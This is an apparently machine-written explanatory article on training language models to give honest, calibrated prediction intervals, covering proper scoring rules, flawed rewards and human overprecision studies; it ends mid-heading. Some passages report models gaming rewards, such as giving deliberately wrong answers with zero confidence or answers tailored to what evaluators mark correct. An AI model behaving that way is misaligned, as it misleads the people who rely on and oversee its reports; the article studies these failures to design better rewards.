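# Can feedback training teach language models honest prediction intervals?

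## What makes a prediction interval honest

A prediction interval is a range for an unknown quantity, together with a probability that the true value lies inside it. Weather forecasters and economists use these intervals to show how far off their estimates might be, and people now ask large language models for similar estimates. Both people and models usually give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time, and no model's ranges contained it that often. An obvious remedy is to give the forecaster feedback by showing it the true answers. Whether this improves language models' later ranges, and whether the improvement lasts when the subject changes, depends partly on what one wants an interval to be.

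### An interval and its parts

One of Qin and Andriushchenko's questions is about the silver supply deficit in 2025, the amount by which demand exceeds supply. Suppose a forecaster answers "between 80 and 160 million ounces, with 90% probability". The 90% is the interval's nominal level. The two bounds are quantiles, values below which a given share of the probability lies. Here the forecaster sees a 5% chance that the deficit is below 80 million ounces and a 95% chance that it is below 160 million, which leaves 5% for anything higher. The deficit turned out to be 117.6 million ounces, so the interval contained it.

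Without the probability, nobody could check the range properly. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will be between 70 and 76 degrees Fahrenheit. In settled weather, the forecaster may be almost certain of this. In changeable weather, the same forecast may have only a 50% chance of being right, and the listener can't tell which is meant. Even with a stated probability, several ranges can express the same belief. A 50% range may leave 25% on each side, or 20% below and 30% above. When Murphy and Winkler fixed the probability in advance, they therefore asked for central intervals, which leave equal probability on each side, as the silver interval does.

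A single hit or miss reveals little about a 90% interval, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should miss one time in ten. Researchers collect many intervals and compute their coverage, the share that contain the true value. Coverage still varies by chance. Over 100 independent questions, a forecaster whose long-run coverage is exactly 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 90% of a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value, as do about 50% of their 50% intervals. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. A reader could see before the year ended that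 the silver interval was 80 million ounces wide, but checking calibration requires the outcome of that forecast and of many others.

### Honesty and calibration

A 90% interval is honest if the forecaster believes there is a 90% chance that the truth lies inside it. Meteorologists have long distinguished how well a forecast matches the forecaster's judgement from how well it matches what happened. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called the first "consistency" and the second "quality". Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, describes "hedging" as occurring whenever judgement and forecast differ.

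An interval can be honest but badly calibrated. Someone who has read one confident article about the silver market may sincerely believe there is a 90% chance that the deficit is between 110 and 120 million ounces. If they form beliefs about other commodities the same way, perhaps four in ten of their 90% intervals will contain the true value. The intervals are still honest because they accurately report the person's beliefs, which are overconfident.

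Two forecasters can both have 90% coverage even when one gives much wider intervals, as in a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. Each day the simulation draws a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the day's outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees μ and uses it gives a 90% interval from μ − 1.64 to μ + 1.64, about 3.3 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day's conditions and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, so the 90% interval is always −2.33 to 2.33, about 4.7 units wide.

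Now suppose that the climatological interval comes from a forecaster who has seen μ. On a day when μ is 2, this forecaster can work out that the outcome has only a 63% chance of falling between −2.33 and 2.33. On a day when μ is 0, the chance is 98%. The intervals are calibrated, because the stated 90% is right on average over the days, but they are dishonest, because 90% is almost never what the forecaster believes on the day. If the forecaster had not seen μ, the same intervals would be both honest and calibrated, though less sharp than intervals that used μ.

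An interval can be dishonest in this sense without any intention to deceive. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked participants for intervals at a given confidence level, such as 90%, for quantities like the population of Spain. The participants later estimated that their intervals would contain the true value much less often, for example half the time. Their intervals were too narrow to reflect their own doubt, apparently because they did not know how wide a 90% interval has to be.

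One way to fix ranges that are too narrow is to correct the report without changing the belief behind it. *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, addresses the problem that people who know subjective ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, and can't tell how much more to widen them. The post proposes using a fixed procedure to produce a range that is deliberately too narrow, then widening it. The result is honest if the person believes the widened range, as someone who has learned from the record of past misses presumably does. A computer program that widens another forecaster's ranges by some factor improves the calibration of the published numbers without changing what that forecaster believes.

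With a language model, it is hard to tell what the belief is. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. It treats a belief as something that guides answers across many situations. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. To apply a similar check to the silver interval, a researcher could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, how likely the deficit is to exceed 160 million ounces. An answer far from 5% would show that the interval and the model's other answers do not express a single belief, but not which of them to trust. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious, and holds that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers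 cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. Calibration can still be measured in that case, because it requires only the intervals and the outcomes.

### Why coverage alone proves little

Suppose a forecaster must give a 90% interval for each of ten numerical questions. The forecaster answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" for nine of them and gives a range so narrow that it is sure to miss for the tenth. Nine of the ten intervals contain the truth, so coverage is exactly 90%, but nobody has learned anything about any of the quantities. None of the intervals is honest either, because the forecaster does not have 90% confidence in any of them, being certain that nine contain the truth and expecting the tenth to miss.

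Statisticians know this trick well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), which covers methods that set the width of new intervals from past errors, describes a version that works for any nominal level. The method returns every possible value with the stated probability, and nothing otherwise. The book also proves that, for quantities that vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for each individual case, whatever process generated the data, must return a range of infinite length at least 90% of the time. Such a method does no better than the trick. Useful methods guarantee coverage only on average over many cases, or make assumptions about the data.

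Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its ranges after each new outcome to hold coverage at a target over time. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) notes that such methods sometimes produce infinite or empty ranges by accident. Feedback on hits and misses alone, with no penalty for width, allows any forecaster, including a language model, to meet its coverage target with such ranges.

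Two further measurements can detect the trick. The first is coverage within groups of similar intervals, which is 100% for the nine boundless ranges and zero for the tiny one. The second is width. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters make their distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. By that standard, the forecaster who uses μ ranks above the one who ignores it. A suitable score can combine width and misses in a single number.

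### Overprecision, and confidence in an answer

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence, using examples from a classroom quiz. A student who believes she got five of ten questions right when she got three overestimates her performance. If she believes her score was the best in the class when half the class did better, her error is overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and it shows up as intervals that are too narrow. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) describes it as placing too much probability around the favoured answer.

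These errors do not always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Overprecision can also occur when people have low expectations. In another of Moore and Healy's examples, 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five out of ten, so no more than about 10 should have scored five or higher, but 20 scored above five. A language model that readily admits to making mistakes may likewise give ranges that are far too narrow.

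Much of the research on language models measures the stated probability that an answer is right, rather than intervals. A model picks an option in a multiple-choice test and gives a confidence of, for example, 80%, and researchers check whether such answers are correct 80% of the time. To compute a common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), they group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Moore and Healy objected to asking people for their confidence in each answer because this format mixes two errors. People who are too sure that they answered a question correctly are both overestimating their performance and showing overprecision.

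A numerical question can fix the probability and ask the forecaster for an interval, or it can fix the interval's width and ask for the probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second format in a test called LifeEval. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, models stated 34.2% on average, while the correct figure was 9.6%.

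Good results in one format do not carry over to the other. In Murphy and Winkler's Denver experiment, two experienced weather forecasters gave ranges at fixed levels of 50% and 75%, and their coverage came very close to those levels. Two colleagues gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width, and their probabilities were considerably too high on average. With only four forecasters, the difference might come from the people rather than the format. By contrast, Soll and Klayman (2004) found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people were much more overconfident when giving ranges than when choosing between two answers. So a model with a low ECE on multiple-choice questions may still be overprecise about the silver deficit.

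### How a language model states a number, and what feedback changes

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and a number such as 117.6 may take several. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model produces the bounds "80" and "160" in the same way. Its probability of writing "80" as the lower bound differs from the probability that the deficit is below 80, and the procedure does not force the written bound to be the 5% quantile of any distribution. The same prompt can also yield a different interval on a second run.

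Feedback can reach this process by three routes. Two of them change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine the token probabilities.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model example questions with target answers, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For intervals this raises a practical problem, because the world supplies the outcome (117.6) and no interval. Somebody has to construct a target range, for instance from the errors that the model made on similar questions.
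- **Reinforcement learning** needs no target. The model writes an interval, a program scores it against the outcome, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. Everything then depends on the score. A reward for hits alone would favour boundless ranges.
- **In-context feedback** leaves the weights as they are. The prompt contains earlier questions, the model's intervals and the true answers, and the model writes its next interval with that record in view. The effect ends when the record drops out of the prompt.

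All three routes compare what the model wrote with what happened, and none of them measures what the model believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They give the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but have no measurements of sunshine. One possible system reports its best guess on every question. Another gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. The two give identical answers to the questions that the developers can check, so feedback cannot distinguish between them, but their answers about sunshine may differ.

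They also showed that correct feedback can make honest answers the best policy under certain conditions. Numerical forecasts are a fairly favourable case, since figures like the silver deficit eventually become public. The risk is that, for quantities nobody will ever measure, a model trained on published figures might repeat the interval widths that scored well in training instead of stating its real uncertainty.

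## Which rewards make an honest interval the best answer

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the honest interval needs to score best. Under any score, a lucky guess may beat the honest interval on a single question, but a score can make honesty best on average. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if reporting what a forecaster believes always has the best expected score, calculated from those same beliefs. The usual proper rule for intervals treats each bound as a quantile and scores it with the pinball loss.

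### The pinball loss

Suppose a forecaster reports q as the quantile at level τ (for the 5% quantile, τ = 0.05), and the outcome is y. The pinball loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

Lower scores are better. For a 5% quantile q, each unit of distance between q and the outcome adds 0.05 to the score when the outcome is above q and 0.95 when it is below, so the best q is one that the outcome will rarely fall below.

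Differentiating the expected loss shows exactly where. Let F(q) be the probability, in the forecaster's belief, that the outcome is at or below q, and raise q by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above q, and the loss falls at the rate τ. With probability F(q) the outcome is below q, and the loss rises at the rate 1 − τ. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

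The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is negative while q is below the τ quantile and positive once q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. This holds whatever the shape of the belief. The loss can be used to elicit an expert's opinion of a quantile (*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, 2025).

### From two quantiles to an interval

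Adding the pinball losses for the 5% quantile, l, and the 95% quantile, u, gives a score for a central 90% interval. Let α be the probability left outside, here 0.1. When the outcome is inside, the two losses add up to (α/2) × (u − l). When it is below l, they add up to the same amount plus l − y, and the other side works the same way. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score that Winkler proposed in 1972:

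interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

At the 90% level, each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds 20 points to the score. The silver forecast of 80 to 160 million ounces scores 80, its width, because the outcome of 117.6 was inside. A forecast of 120 to 130 would have missed by 2.4 and scored 10 + 48 = 58, which is lower and therefore better on this one question.

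Suppose the forecaster's belief is a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The honest 90% interval runs from 83.6 to 116.4. The table compares it with other intervals around 100, with averages computed from that belief.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 32.9 | 8.4 | 41 |
| Somewhat too narrow | 80% | 25.6 | 18.9 | 45 |
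| Half as wide | 59% | 16.4 | 46.2 | 63 |
| Twice as wide | 99.9% | 65.8 | under 0.1 | 66 |

The honest interval scores best because widening it slightly would, on average, raise the penalty for width as much as it lowers the penalty for misses. Moving both bounds outward by one unit adds 2 points for width on every question and removes 20 points of miss penalty whenever the outcome lies outside. At 90% coverage, the outcome lies outside one time in ten, so the reduction also averages 2 points.

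Near the optimum, though, the incentive to be honest is weak. An interval with 80% coverage scores only 3 points worse on average than the honest one. It scores better on about 81% of outcomes but much worse on the rest, and a learner has to see a good number of those before the wider, honest interval has the better average score.

### Rewards that fail

A reward for coverage alone favours infinitely wide intervals, and a reward for narrowness alone favours a single point. Squared error also fails to reward an honest width. If it applies to the interval's midpoint, the best midpoint is the expected value, 100, and the width doesn't affect the score. If it applies to each bound, the best value for both is 100, so the interval shrinks to a point.

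A more tempting design gives one point for a hit and subtracts a little for width, say 0.01 points per unit, but the coverage it rewards most depends on the forecaster's standard deviation. For the forecaster above, the best interval has 90% coverage, which is almost exactly right. If the standard deviation is 5, the best interval has 96% coverage. At 20 it has 76%, and at 40 the best answer is a single point, because any added width loses more points than the extra chance of a hit gains. The reward therefore favors the most overconfident intervals on the hardest questions. The interval score avoids this because its penalty grows with the distance of the miss, so greater uncertainty increases the expected penalty for missing as well as the penalty for width.

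Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score makes the best answers exactly the intervals with 90% probability, central or not. Suppose two beliefs both give interval A a 90% probability, while one gives interval B 95% and the other gives it 85%. Under each belief, A must have the better expected score, because A is a correct answer and B is not. A forecaster who thinks the two beliefs equally likely gives both intervals a 90% probability, so they should have equal expected scores. But each interval's expected score is now the average of its expected scores under the two beliefs, so A still scores better. Brehmer and Gneiting also prove that, for broad classes of beliefs, no score makes the shortest 90% interval the best answer. A developer who wants honest intervals should therefore ask for central ones.

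If the question fixes the interval's width, rewarding only hits is enough to make an honest answer the best one. The best answer places the interval where it is most likely to contain the outcome, but that position reveals little about how uncertain the forecaster is.

Even a proper score can fail if answers that a program can't read get the wrong reward. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how fast pieces of code will run, gives such answers a reward of zero. That is safe if readable answers earn zero or more. But if the reward were minus the interval score, an honest interval would earn about −41 in the example above, and the model would do best by writing nonsense, which would earn zero.

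### Quantities of very different sizes

A range of 1 to 2 million for a city's population has a width of a million, while a range of 2% to 4% for inflation has a width of 2. If a model trains on both questions, the population question will account for almost all of the average score. Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark instead computes the interval score on the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome, so the width depends on the ratio of the bounds. In both ranges above, the upper bound is twice the lower, so both have a width of log 2, about 0.69.

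The rule stays proper because the logarithm preserves order. The outcome is below q exactly when its logarithm is below log q, so the 5% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5% quantile, and the honest bounds remain the best ones. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the same holds for any strictly increasing function. However, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that in scores of this form, the same function sets both the penalty for extra width and the penalty for missing by a given distance, so a designer can't choose the two separately.

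Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn against computing a score and then taking its logarithm. The logarithm shrinks large penalties most, and in their simulated example overconfident models scored best. Dividing the error by the outcome can also make a score improper. Misses are then penalized less when the outcome is large, so a forecaster can expect a better score by lowering both bounds. Dividing by an earlier value, such as last year's, avoids this problem because that value is already known when the forecast is made.

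Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. This is a problem for a quantity like the silver deficit, which would be negative if there were a surplus. For counts that may be zero, Bosse and colleagues add a small constant to forecasts and outcomes before taking logarithms. Their rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference for values more than five times its size.

### Scoring a set of sampled answers

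A language model can also express uncertainty through the spread of its answers when it answers the same question many times. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suits this format because it compares a whole distribution with the outcome. It is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes how averaging interval scores at several nominal levels approximates it. An equivalent formula uses two independent draws, X and X′, from the predicted distribution:

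CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

A lower score is again better. The score rises as the draws get farther from the outcome and falls as they get farther from each other. If spread did not lower the score, the best policy would be to give the median every time.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, turn this into a reward for individual answers. The CRPS scores the whole set of answers, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer to determine which ones to make more probable. To get an answer's reward, they take the reward for the whole set, which is the negative of its CRPS, and subtract the reward for the set without that answer.

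In their example, the target is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. These are 2, 1 and 3 away from the target, an average of 2. The distances between the answers are 1, 4 and 5. The credit for spread is half the average distance across all nine combinations, which count each pair in both orders and each answer paired with itself. That comes to 20/18, or 1.11, so the reward is −2 + 1.11 = −0.89. Without the 8, the average distance from the target is 1.5 and the credit for spread is 0.25, so the reward is −1.25. Including the 8 therefore raises the reward by 0.36.

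| Answer | Reward for squared error | Reward for the set without this answer | Leave-one-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

The 8 is three times as far from the target as the 4 but earns as much, because it is the only answer above the target. The 3 adds little beyond the 4. Squared error would penalize the 8 most. Park and colleagues show why squared error removes all spread. The expected squared error of an answer is the variance of the outcome, which the model can't change, plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean. Any answer away from the mean increases the total.

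With a finite number of answers, the leave-one-out reward is not quite proper. Pairing each answer with itself adds zeros to the average, so with K answers the credit for spread is only (K − 1)/K of what it should be. Park and colleagues describe the objective as slightly conservative about spread, but the effect is larger than that may suggest. With their 12 answers per question and a belief with a standard deviation of 10, the best bell curve for the model to sample from has a standard deviation of about 8.5. Its central 90% interval would contain the outcome only 84% of the time. Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by K(K − 1) instead of K² would remove the shortfall.

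This reward trains the spread of repeated answers, so a user who wants an interval has to sample many answers and take their quantiles. A model trained this way might still write poor bounds when asked for them directly.

### Rewards for stated confidence

When a model states its confidence, c, in an answer instead of giving an interval, the Brier penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The log penalty is −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. Both scores are proper, but if either is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. If it instead gave an answer it was 70% sure of and said so, its expected Brier penalty would be 0.21.

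Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards rule this out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their theorem comes down to two conditions:

- As confidence rises, f must not fall and g must not rise, and the gain in f must stand to the loss in g as 1 − c stands to c. At 80% confidence, a small increase may add one unit to the reward for being right if it takes four from the reward for being wrong. This makes the true probability the best confidence to state.
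- At a confidence of zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. This makes it worthwhile to try.

RLCR, introduced by Damani, Puri and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for correctness minus the Brier penalty, and it meets both conditions. Doubling the penalty violates the second condition. The expected reward at an honest confidence p is then p(2p − 1), which is negative below 50%, so the model does better to give a wrong answer on purpose with 0% confidence, which scores zero. Tan and colleagues observed this in a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on questions with some of the source passages removed. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when the model was trained for correctness alone. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero.

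The log score's penalty has no limit, so for a right answer given with confidence near zero, it can exceed any fixed bonus for correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for bounded rewards in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They prove that a bounded proper rule with a large enough bonus rewards both accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues show that the reward does not have to be bounded. At confidence c, one of their rewards gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The reward for a wrong answer has no lower limit as confidence approaches 100%, but the rule still rewards both accuracy and calibration because right and wrong answers receive the same reward at zero confidence. They also found that a log reward scaled down enough to be safe above a confidence of about 0.5% did not reduce accuracy, and they suggest clipping the confidence to stay in that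 range.

Interval forecasts are safe from this kind of deliberate failure, since nothing the model writes can make the silver deficit easier to predict. The argument for bounding the score still partly applies, because the interval score has no upper limit and one very large miss can outweigh hundreds of ordinary results in a training run. But simply capping the score rewards overconfidence on hard questions. With a cap of 100 points, a forecaster whose belief has a standard deviation of 100 needs a 90% interval 329 units wide, which scores the full 100 every time. An interval 50 units wide scores 50 when it hits and at most 100 when it misses. It is safer to apply a bounded, strictly increasing function to the interval's endpoints and the outcome before scoring. The rule then stays proper, by Brehmer and Gneiting's result, and the penalty for any miss has a fixed limit.

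### What a proper reward leaves open

The proof that honesty is best averages the score over the forecaster's own belief. Training averages it over the outcomes that actually occurred, so the best policy is to give the intervals that best fit those outcomes, given what the model can tell about each question. These intervals are calibrated on the training questions, but that doesn't establish that they match what the model believes.

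Even when a reward makes honesty the best policy, training may not reach it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the results of gene experiments, using the log score as the reward. One popular algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training with GRPO produced severe overconfidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.29. Without the division, the error was 0.04.

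The same division would distort an interval score. Suppose the sampled intervals for a question have the same centre and differ slightly in width. Widening an interval by one unit on each side lowers the reward by 2 points if the outcome is inside all the intervals and raises it by 18 if the outcome is outside them all. These effects balance at 90% coverage, because nine losses of 2 points equal one gain of 18. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two effects equally large, so they balance at 50% coverage instead. A proper reward could therefore teach a model to give 50% intervals and label them 90%.

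A model may also be unable to represent the best answer. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model with the lowest proper loss in a limited family can be miscalibrated, even if the family contains a calibrated one. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper proves that a predictor is close to calibrated if no gentle adjustment of its stated probabilities would noticeably reduce the loss. A comparable check for intervals is to multiply every width by, for example, 1.3. If that improves the average score, training has stopped too early or converged to a suboptimal solution.

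When a model can't give the correct distribution, the choice of score determines which wrong one is rewarded most. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the CRPS penalises a distribution stretched by some factor more than one shrunk by the same factor. For a true standard deviation of 10, the expected CRPS is 5.6 for the correct bell curve, 6.1 for one with half the spread and 6.6 for one with twice the spread. The log score usually penalises the narrower distribution more. A model trained on the CRPS will therefore tend to give intervals that are too narrow if it can't get its uncertainty right.

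A proper reward also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell hard questions from easy ones. Suppose that the standard deviation is 5 on half the questions and 20 on the rest. A forecaster who can't tell them apart does best by giving an interval about 51 units wide on every question. These intervals contain practically all the outcomes on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones, or 90% overall, and the expected score is 70 (lower is better). A forecaster who can tell them apart scores 52. Both are honest and calibrated on average. The model is rewarded for telling the questions apart, but it can only learn to do so if something in the question, or in its own internal state, indicates the difficulty.

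Finally, a strategy that is optimal on the training questions may not be optimal on others. If a model's ranges for commodity prices are consistently half as wide as they should be, doubling every width earns nearly as much reward on those questions as recognising when it is guessing. On a subject where its ranges were too narrow by some other factor, or already wide enough, doubling them would give the wrong coverage. Buchweitz and colleagues add that when the distribution of outcomes shifts, a forecaster can sometimes improve its expected score under a proper rule by reporting something other than its judgement.

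## How narrow people's intervals are, and why

When people give ranges they say they are 90% sure of, the ranges typically contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time. The error can be expensive. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (2008), describe a US manufacturer that sized a new factory using its marketing staff's projected range of sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet the demand.

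### What the experiments measured

Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982) examined how well untrained people state probability distributions for unknown quantities. In experiments like theirs, people give several quantiles for a figure that the researcher can look up. Typically, 20% to 45% of the true values fall outside the central 98% interval, when only 2% should. The central 50% interval does better, with 55% to 75% of the true values falling outside it when half should. Alpert and Raiffa begged their participants to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractiles are quantiles), but training brought only a modest improvement.

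Soll and Klayman asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, then worked out how wide the ranges should have been given how much people knew. Some ranges were only 40% as wide as necessary. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the truth 49% of the time, so a shortfall of this size would roughly explain the usual coverage.

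Most of these experiments tested students on trivia, so they leave open whether people do better on subjects they know. McKenzie and colleagues put the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the correct answer. The table compares the results with those of three earlier studies of professionals that they review, by Russo and Schoemaker, Önkal and colleagues, and Tomassini and colleagues.

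| Study | Who answered, and about what | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Experts, percentages | 90% | 44% |
| | Novices, percentages | 90% | 41% |
| | Experts, other quantities | 90% | 43% |
| | Novices, other quantities | 90% | 36% |
| Russo and Schoemaker | Advertising, oil and money managers, on their own fields | 90% and 95% | 40–60% |
| Önkal and colleagues | Professionals and amateurs, on exchange rates | 90% | 40–56% |
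| Tomassini and colleagues | Auditors, on account balances | 98% | 93% |

On the percentage questions, the difference in coverage between experts and novices was small enough to be chance. The experts knew more, and their ranges were centred closer to the truth, which raises coverage. But their ranges were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Experts did somewhat better on the other quantities, mainly because the students gave ranges that were too narrow for the IT industry's very large numbers, where the true values averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions.

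The auditors are the exception, but expertise may not be the reason. The experimenters had trained them in detail on probability distributions and let them revise their answers, and the study had no novices for comparison.

Another 136 students guessed how often the first groups' ranges on the percentage questions contained the truth. They guessed 48% for novices, which was fairly close, and 75% for experts, which was far too high. So people who consult an expert for a range will probably trust it too much, even though it is more informative than a novice's.

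### Changing the question

The wording of a question strongly affects the intervals people give, although someone with a settled belief about a quantity should give the same 90% interval however the question is put. Soll and Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave the lower and upper bounds separately than when they gave a single range. In an experiment with 80% intervals, single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% for intervals built from separate bounds. Giving separate bounds may help because people search their memory twice, once for reasons the number might be low and once for reasons it might be high.

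Changing the requested probability may have very little effect on how wide people make their ranges. In one comparison, people's 99% ranges were not measurably wider than their 75% ranges. For a bell curve, the 99% range should be more than twice as wide.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge tested a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates) in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). The method divides all possible values into ranges, and people say how likely each range is instead of giving an interval themselves. For a percentage, there might be ten ranges, from 0–10% to 91–100%. A program then computes the 90% interval from the answers. These intervals were wider than the ones people gave directly and contained the truth more often, and sometimes the overprecision disappeared. People who had used the method also considered a broader range of values when they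 later gave ordinary intervals.

Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form produced some of the extra width. Someone faced with ten sliders may feel obliged to put a little probability on each, even for outcomes they consider impossible. That would widen the computed interval without making the person any less sure. To test this, they ran ten preregistered studies in which everyone made a best guess, some people also filled in a whole distribution, and everyone then answered the same questions about how confident they were in their guess.

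In the second study, football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses landed within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance at 60%. Filling in a distribution raised that estimate by about four percentage points compared with making a guess alone, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower the estimate. Filling in a distribution also raised estimates in most of the other studies, whether people guessed before or after doing so. A few comparisons went the other way, all in a single study and none statistically significant.

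Their last two studies looked for the cause. Ticking the ranges that might contain the answer did not change confidence, but dividing the probability among the ranges raised it by about five points. Most people put most of the probability close to their own guess, and seeing this apparently reassured them. The original suspicion also had some support, since more than 60% of the people who ticked the possible ranges first went on to give some probability to a range they had not ticked. That isn't conclusive, because a person might reasonably leave a 1% outcome unticked.

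The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Hu and Simmons also computed 90% intervals from their participants' distributions, and in most of the studies these were wider than intervals people gave directly, as Haran and colleagues had found. But they could not reproduce the carry-over to later, ordinary intervals. SPIES therefore looks like a good way to get better-calibrated intervals from people, but there is little sign that it makes them doubt their guesses more. If some of the added width covers outcomes that a person thinks impossible, the interval is less honest than its coverage suggests.

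Hu and Simmons's results also cast some doubt on intervals as a measure of confidence. In the football study, participants could bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess. Their stated confidence moderately predicted whether they would bet (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of their intervals hardly predicted it.

### Random error and small samples

Some overprecision would appear even if people's intervals were the right width on average. Suppose half of someone's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are one and a half times as wide. With bell-curve errors, the narrow ones contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. The wide intervals can't make up for the narrow ones because coverage can't go above 100%. Soll and Klayman confirmed that variation in width can produce overconfidence this way, but concluded that the main cause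 was intervals that were systematically too narrow.

A second explanation is that people judge the spread of a quantity from the few similar cases they can remember. Someone estimating the population of an unfamiliar city might think of four comparable cities and give the range from the smallest to the largest. If the new city is a random draw from the same group, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth in size. It has a two in five chance of being the smallest or the largest, so the range will contain it only 60% of the time. With three remembered cities, coverage drops to 50%. Reaching 90% takes 19 cities, which is more than most people can hold in mind.

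This would explain why expertise helps so little. The cities an expert remembers are more relevant, so their values lie closer together and closer to the right answer, but coverage depends only on how many cities come to mind. The explanation fits less well with people's impressions of familiar things. If people relied on three or four cases, they should badly underestimate how much commuting times or incomes vary, but Soll and colleagues found that they don't.

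### Doubt that people feel but do not add

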